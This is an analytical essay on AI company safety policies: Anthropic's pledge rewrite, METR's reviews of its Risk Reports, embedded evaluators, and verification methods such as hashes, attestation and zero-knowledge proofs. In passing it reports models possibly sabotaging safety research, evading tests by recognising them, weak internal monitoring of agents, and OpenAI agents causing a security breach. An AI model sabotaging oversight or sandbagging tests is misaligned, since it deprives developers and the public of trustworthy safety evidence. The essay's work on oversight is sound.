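Karnofsky's account of the original aims is plausible, and the escape clauses support it. It is less convincing as an answer to the complaint, because people relied on what Anthropic and its staff told them, and few of them would have known what the designers privately hoped for. Karnofsky also has an interest, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

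GovAI's researchers reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since the company would attract less attention by reporting high risk than by breaking a promise to pause. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

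GovAI still thought Anthropic could have promised more. It could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have kept either promise without depending on its rivals or losing the lead. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return.

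### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had escape clauses well before Anthropic's rewrite. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its protections would work for society only if other companies had similar ones, and that it might not adopt them otherwise.

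| Policy | What competitors would have to do | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Reach a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections | It might lower its protections, and would urge the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It might lower its requirements, after confirming that the risks had changed and saying so publicly, and would stay more protective than the competitor |
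| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | It might not adopt its own |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Be clearly behind in building a highly capable model | It would delay its own until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, for as long as it kept a significant lead |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | All have strong protections for such models | It would delay its own until its protections were as good |

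OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the three that allow a company to lower its standards, because it requires OpenAI to announce what it is doing and to judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. It doesn't specify how many companies must hold back, or whether Google would tell anyone that it was relying on the clause.

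GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if its rivals were careless, whereas under the new clauses it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The two policies might often lead to the same result if Anthropic knew everything about its rivals, but they differ greatly when it knows little. The old policy required Anthropic to keep its protections when it was unsure about its rivals, while the new one requires it to pause only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, or "strong evidence" that all relevant competitors are safe. Companies that keep their models and safeguards secret rarely give each other such evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clauses apply.

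Under a milder clause, if a competitor introduces a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This clause is more likely to matter in practice because it requires evidence about only one protection at one company.

### Six weeks in November

Anthropic did eventually pause some of its work on its own. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons: to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces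 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also recently postponed some launches because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while testing it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) put the effect much lower in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay.

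The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept it up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

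The delay is hard to read as a signal. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors apparently didn't expect it to cost the company much. Anthropic also announced the delay in the same month as its stock market debut. Days before the debut, a coalition of critics had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be risky, because an employee might expose it. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the pause is real, though the evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to.

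Still, the delay weakens the race argument a little. Anthropic paused one part of its work without waiting for its rivals, and so did OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that a security breach by OpenAI's own AI agents had forced it to pause training. Companies seem able to pause briefly even in a close race. But the old pledge might have required Anthropic to stop for years, and neither company has come close to that. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that if Anthropic ceased to believe that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a unilateral promise to pause, but it depends entirely on what the company believes.

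### The old and new policies compared

| Criterion | The pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | The policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Good for level 3, poor for the levels above it, which Anthropic left largely undefined | Good for publishing reports and keeping existing protections, poor for when it would pause |
| Observability | Weak: outsiders could see a launch, but couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold | Better: reports are due every few months and most goals are public |
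| Cost | Potentially very high | Moderate: staff time and the embarrassment of admitting to risks |
| Durability | Failed: Anthropic removed it | Weak: Anthropic revised the policy four times in under five months |
| Independent checking | Weak: the company assessed its own models, with some advice from outside experts | Somewhat better: the trust can request a review, but few reports require one |
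| Consequence | Bad publicity | Mostly bad publicity, since Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal duties |

The old pledge by itself was weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety than it seemed. Keeping it could have been very expensive, but that could only show commitment if the company couldn't escape the cost. A careless company could have made the same pledge in 2023, when the costly thresholds were far away, and planned to rewrite it before they mattered. Anthropic's work on its level 3 protections is some evidence that it had no such plan.

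Version 3.4 is easier to check and requires less of Anthropic. Outsiders can tell whether the company published a Risk Report on time and whether it met a goal by its deadline, and so track whether it keeps its word. That record would be weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if keeping its word meant losing the lead.

Anthropic could have made either policy more durable without promising a longer pause. For example, it could have required the trust's consent for any change that weakened the policy, or delayed such changes for six months before they took effect. Under version 3.4, the board must consult the trust about changes but doesn't need its agreement, and Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

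## How can a company prove a claim without publishing its secrets?

A company can show its evidence in confidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a judgement. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report this way in the spring of 2026. It agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. A model that could replace researchers might advance dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, faster than people could prepare for them. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule out this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important survey question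 was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (8 May), the lowest answer the sixteen staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have received sixteen reassuring answers. A 40% chance of replacing junior researchers would be a poor reason to call the risk very low, even though it isn't a 40% chance of catastrophe. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

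Five of the sixteen first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to ask what they had meant, and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and that one hadn't directly answered.

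Questioning only the people who give worrying answers can skew a survey even if nobody intends it. Some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have misread the question too, but Anthropic followed up only with the other five. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also noticed that Anthropic opened the survey by telling staff it would be used to rule a higher danger level in or out, and that the table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well. In a 2025 experiment, it had found that experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

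METR objected to the logic as well as the survey. A model might run every experiment and write all the code while people only chose the research direction. That wouldn't be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, mostly because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original Risk Report. The outside evidence is a good reason to believe that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but it doesn't help much with the next model, because a company has no record of public use to examine before release.

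| Fact | Could the public have learned it without METR? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees | Yes, from Anthropic's own documents |
| Five of them first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up | Yes, from the system card for Opus 4.6 |
| The lowest possible answer was "under 50%" | No, because Anthropic showed the questions only to METR |
| One of the five never directly confirmed the reported result | No |
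| The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | No |
| Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and removed nothing from it | No, unless Anthropic had chosen to disclose it |

A careful reader of the system card could have been suspicious of the five, but couldn't have discovered that Anthropic's summary was wrong about one of them. METR learned of that error from correspondence with the company. It expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and wrote a second version of its review to account for the correction.

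Anthropic could veto the review, which makes it slightly less informative. If a company can block unfavourable reviews, the public sees only those the company is willing to accept. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if the review had never appeared.

### What reviewers learned from the private versions

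METR's later reviews show that redactions can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the danger of a model working against its operators, and METR published a review of that part on 20 October. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The unredacted report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) explains that these examples persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were more dangerous. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

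In the public version of the August report, Anthropic also wrote that AI was speeding up its own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the thresholds in the company's policy, and readers would have wanted to know how close the estimate was.

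Private evidence can also support what a company has said in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report, and Anthropic again had a veto. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company that the risk of Opus 4.6 helping someone make known weapons was very low but not negligible, and that the risk from new weapons was low but considerably more uncertain.

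### Evaluators inside the building

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on things a tester can't learn by examining the model, such as whether the company monitors everything its staff use the model for. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than usual.

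In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since offered quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. The exceptions are customer data, confidential legal advice and, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak the design by accident, and because the design seldom matters for judging risk. It will share such details when they are relevant, after an internal approval. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to talk to the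 METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

This worry about leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, each with a specific job: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the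 terms of its work. Apollo's terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with no announced end date | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
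| Scope | Anthropic's overall risk, incidents and safety practices | The quality of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team, with a few exceptions | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, with selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some of the researchers |
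| What the company can remove | Material in categories agreed in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls into them | Intellectual property and any other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | No results about unreleased models | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way |
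| Can the reviewer say how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable to" what an employee has, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily but regards it as a retreat from the promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a separate pledge, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and it may well have kept that pledge.

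Two of OpenAI's restrictions could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a safety test short to meet a deadline, and nobody wrote this down. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it and can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't tell the public what it finds, and outsiders have no other way to learn about that model. Transluce will send its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone above OpenAI's managers will read it.

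A narrow assignment has advantages. A team with six weeks to answer one question may do so more thoroughly than six people examining a whole company. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse. METR has already found problems through small, specific projects. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

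### When the reviewer can publish the verdict but not the evidence

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first study from a long stay inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, about how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

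The public can check only part of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader range than the categories in its October announcement. METR had begun the work in August, before that announcement.

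Anthropic's reason for withholding its methods is reasonable, because a rival that copied them would narrow the gap and speed up the race. But as Anthropic gets better at using AI to speed up research, its methods become more dangerous to publish, and the public will see less of the evidence for the most alarming conclusions. Readers then have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

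Reviewers have nonetheless gained some freedom. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its Risk Reports in May and October, even though METR had said in the spring that it wanted to move away from vetoes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, the participants could approve what METR disclosed about them but couldn't block the report. METR said it hadn't designed this pilot "to provide robust accountability". Anthropic now gives up its veto in two of its three tiers of access. But according to 春夏冬, only METR has reached the top tier, and the company's other evaluators are at an early stage, with less access and weaker rights to publish.

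### Government testers

Government institutes have some advantages over private reviewers. Their funding doesn't come from AI companies or from donors who care about AI risk, and their staff can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that no company could give a nonprofit. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and later published a report.

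But the institutes have mostly depended on companies' cooperation, and companies may control what the public learns about the results. Replying to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo. It said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates, which is better than a last-minute test. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decided which findings were relevant. An institute's own report is a better source for what it found than a paragraph in a system card, which is the company's summary.

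Governments have interests too. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may be reluctant to announce that one of them has built something dangerous, and a new administration can quickly change an institute's priorities.

### Can a reviewer be independent of the company that lets it in?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking. METR also helped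 invent the kind of safety policy it now reviews.

METR's public criticism of Anthropic is the best evidence of its independence. METR reported that Anthropic had misreported a survey, that the evidence for one of Anthropic's conclusions was inadequate, and that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked. A reviewer trying to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to publish such findings. But METR also agreed with Anthropic in these cases that the overall risk was low, which may have been true. Outsiders will know more about METR's independence once it has reviewed a model that is too dangerous to use and they can see whether it says so.

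METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need any one company's money. But donors can have conflicts of interest too. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the best-known donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic, so it is worth checking who funds a reviewer as well as who hires it.

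Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for its evaluations. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival. But it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and finding that a leading model is unsafe would hurt that business. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from governments or from a fund with many contributors, and says it pays directly because neither arrangement exists yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators.

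In all these arrangements the company picked the reviewer, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who come in. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but a company could use the same power to keep out someone known for asking awkward questions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August Risk Report but hadn't done so, and thinks it should next time.

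Outside reviewers may not be fully independent of the labs they review. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is reporting mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing so much money is some evidence of independence, but any reviewer's staff may have worked for a lab or hope to. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which are at least the right remedies.

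A reviewer that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the companies they evaluate, yet METR can't study what happens inside Anthropic unless Anthropic lets it in. METR might soften a criticism to avoid being shut out. This is less likely because METR works with several companies and could survive losing one. Expelling METR after a harsh report would also look terrible, so Anthropic took a moderate risk by letting it in. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the main weakness of this comparison is that a bank can't expel its government examiners.

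Financial auditing shows that an audit can be sound even when the client pays for it, but that the arrangement needs oversight. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 the United States barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set up a regulator to inspect auditors.

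Auditors can be more accurate when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluation has none of these arrangements so far. Anthropic acknowledges that it also has no agreed standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, adds that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

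### Sealing a test plan before the test

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that a reviewer would otherwise need. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256, for example, turns "abc" into a 64-character string that begins with ba7816bf. Changing even one letter of a file produces a completely different string. Anyone can compute a file's hash quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

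Suppose a company wants to show that it chose its danger threshold before it knew how its model had done, but doesn't want to publish the test. It could proceed like this:

1. The company writes down its plan. For example: "We will give the model these 100 problems once. If it solves more than 20, we will apply stronger protections."
2. It generates a long random value, equivalent to tossing a coin 128 times, and adds it to the end of the plan.
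3. It computes the hash of the plan and random value together, and publishes the hash somewhere that records the date.
4. It runs the test.
5. It gives the plan and the random value to a reviewer, who computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the model solved 25 problems and the company then changed "20" to "30" in the plan, the hashes wouldn't match, and the reviewer would know the plan had been altered.

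The random value stops outsiders from guessing the threshold. Without it, a rival who knew the wording and the problems could compute the hash for each of the 101 possible thresholds from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The rival would also have to find the right random value among 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a trillion attempts a second would take around ten billion billion years.

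The matching hash proves that this exact plan existed by the time the company published the hash. It doesn't prove that the company followed the plan, or that it hadn't already run the test in secret. The reviewer can make secret rehearsals less useful by adding new problems after that.

A company could also seal several plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result. If it ran ten versions of a test, and a dangerous model had a 20% chance of passing each by luck, the model would have an 89% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). To prevent this, the company could number its sealed plans in a public register and promise to open all of them to the reviewer.

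Hashes can also let a company show a reviewer only a sample of its evidence. The company can hash each of 1,000 test answers separately, then combine the hashes into a single published hash. The reviewer picks 30 answers at random, and the company shows only those, with proof that they belong to the original set. If the company had tampered with 100 answers before publishing the hash, and the reviewer could recognise a false answer, the reviewer would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰).

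This technique is mature and costs almost nothing, since software companies already use hashes every day to check that files are intact. Before its staff survey, Anthropic could have used a hash to seal the questions and a rule for handling worrying answers. METR could then have checked whether Anthropic's follow-up with the five employees was part of the plan. But the hash wouldn't have fixed a question whose lowest answer option was "under 50%".

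### Running the test in sealed hardware

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues suggested using secure chips to verify claims about AI. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The company sends in its model weights and the reviewer sends in the test questions, both encrypted. The chip computes hashes of the program and the weights, runs the test, and produces the score. In a step called attestation, it then signs the hashes and the score with a secret key that only the chip should have. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

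This method protects the company's trade secrets by hiding the model's weights from the reviewer, and it keeps the test clean by hiding the questions from the company. If it works, it proves what score a particular model got on a particular test.

It doesn't prove that customers get the same model. To prove that, the company would also have to run its public service on such chips and let outsiders compare the hashes. Even then, the company might weaken a filter that works outside the model. The chip also can't show whether the test questions were good, or whether the model recognised the test and held back.

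The larger problem is that the company probably owns the machine. This hardware was designed mostly to protect customers' data from remote attackers and cloud providers. A company that wanted to fake a safety test could spend months tampering with the chip in private. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and use them to forge attestations. So for now, the test is more convincing if the machine is in a building that neither the company nor the reviewer controls, with cameras and tamper-proof seals.

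The chips this method needs are already on sale, including versions of the Nvidia processors that run large AI models. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard tests on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. The method is usable in a pilot, but it is not yet strong enough to be the only safeguard against someone determined to cheat.

### Proving a score without showing the model

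A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Imagine that Alice has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Bob holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again, and Alice says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, Bob is therefore nearly certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

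An AI company could use the same idea for a safety score. It would first publish a hash of its model's weights. After running a test, it would produce a mathematical proof of a statement such as "Our model's weights have this hash, and the model gives dangerous help with four of these 100 requests." A reviewer could check the proof without seeing the weights, and wouldn't have to trust the company's machines or the maker of its chips.

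The proof shows that the company did the calculation correctly on the model it had committed to. As with sealed hardware, it can't show that customers use this model, that the test measures the right danger, or that the company tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. If the company chose the 100 requests itself, it could prove a score that is accurate but useless.

The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets, in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a test of 100 short questions would take about a day. Frontier models are many times larger, and tests of AI agents can involve hours of work for each task. Researchers keep reducing the computing that proofs require, but published demonstrations up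 to 2025 mostly used models far smaller than frontier models.

| Method | What it proves | What it can't prove | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a hash of the test plan | The plan existed in this exact form by a certain date | That the company followed it, or hadn't already run the test | Ready, and nearly free |
| Attested test in secure hardware | This model got this score on this test, if nobody has broken into the chip | That customers get the same model, or that the test is good | Hardware on sale and prototypes working, but vulnerable to the machine's owner |
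| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without having to trust the hardware | The same | Works for smaller models, too expensive for most frontier tests |

These methods suit claims about files, dates and calculations. They can't establish whether a manager ignored a warning or whether employees felt free to answer a survey honestly, so companies will still need reviewers who can talk to staff. The methods may be most useful between rivals that would never let each other's inspectors in. One of Anthropic's promises to delay a model depends on evidence about its competitors' protections, and a competitor could supply part of that evidence with an attested test without handing over its model.

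## Who can stop a release, and who is free to speak?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on people who can enforce it. Suppose a safety team finds a serious problem a week before a launch, when customers are expecting the model and the chief executive wants to go ahead. To stop the release, someone must have the authority to overrule the chief executive and be willing to use it. Otherwise, the public may hear about the problem only from an employee.

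### A company with two purposes

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so each company's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

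Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom than those of a public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because the price was so high. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

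However, this legal form mostly allows a company to make sacrifices for safety and rarely forces it to. Directors who release a risky model can argue that the medicines it helps discover will benefit humanity more than a delay would. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue them for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company those shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, formerly a public benefit corporation in Nevada, had done so in 2024.

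### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and now has the right to elect four of seven.

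For three years outsiders couldn't tell how much this right was worth, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that nobody outside knew how. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the agreement four days later, when it filed the documents for its share offering.

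The documents show that the trust's board majority is fragile. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. The seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which normally lets them choose the other three directors. So if management and staff act together, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven seats. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

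The trust hasn't always used its power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. By October one of their seats was empty, and they made up only three of the six directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) notes that the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the others if the chief executive had sided against them.

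The trust also had a vacancy, even after the recent appointment reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The other three trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a specialist in global health, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees like these may be good at noticing when a chief executive is evading questions, but they would probably need help to judge whether a test for biological weapons was sound.

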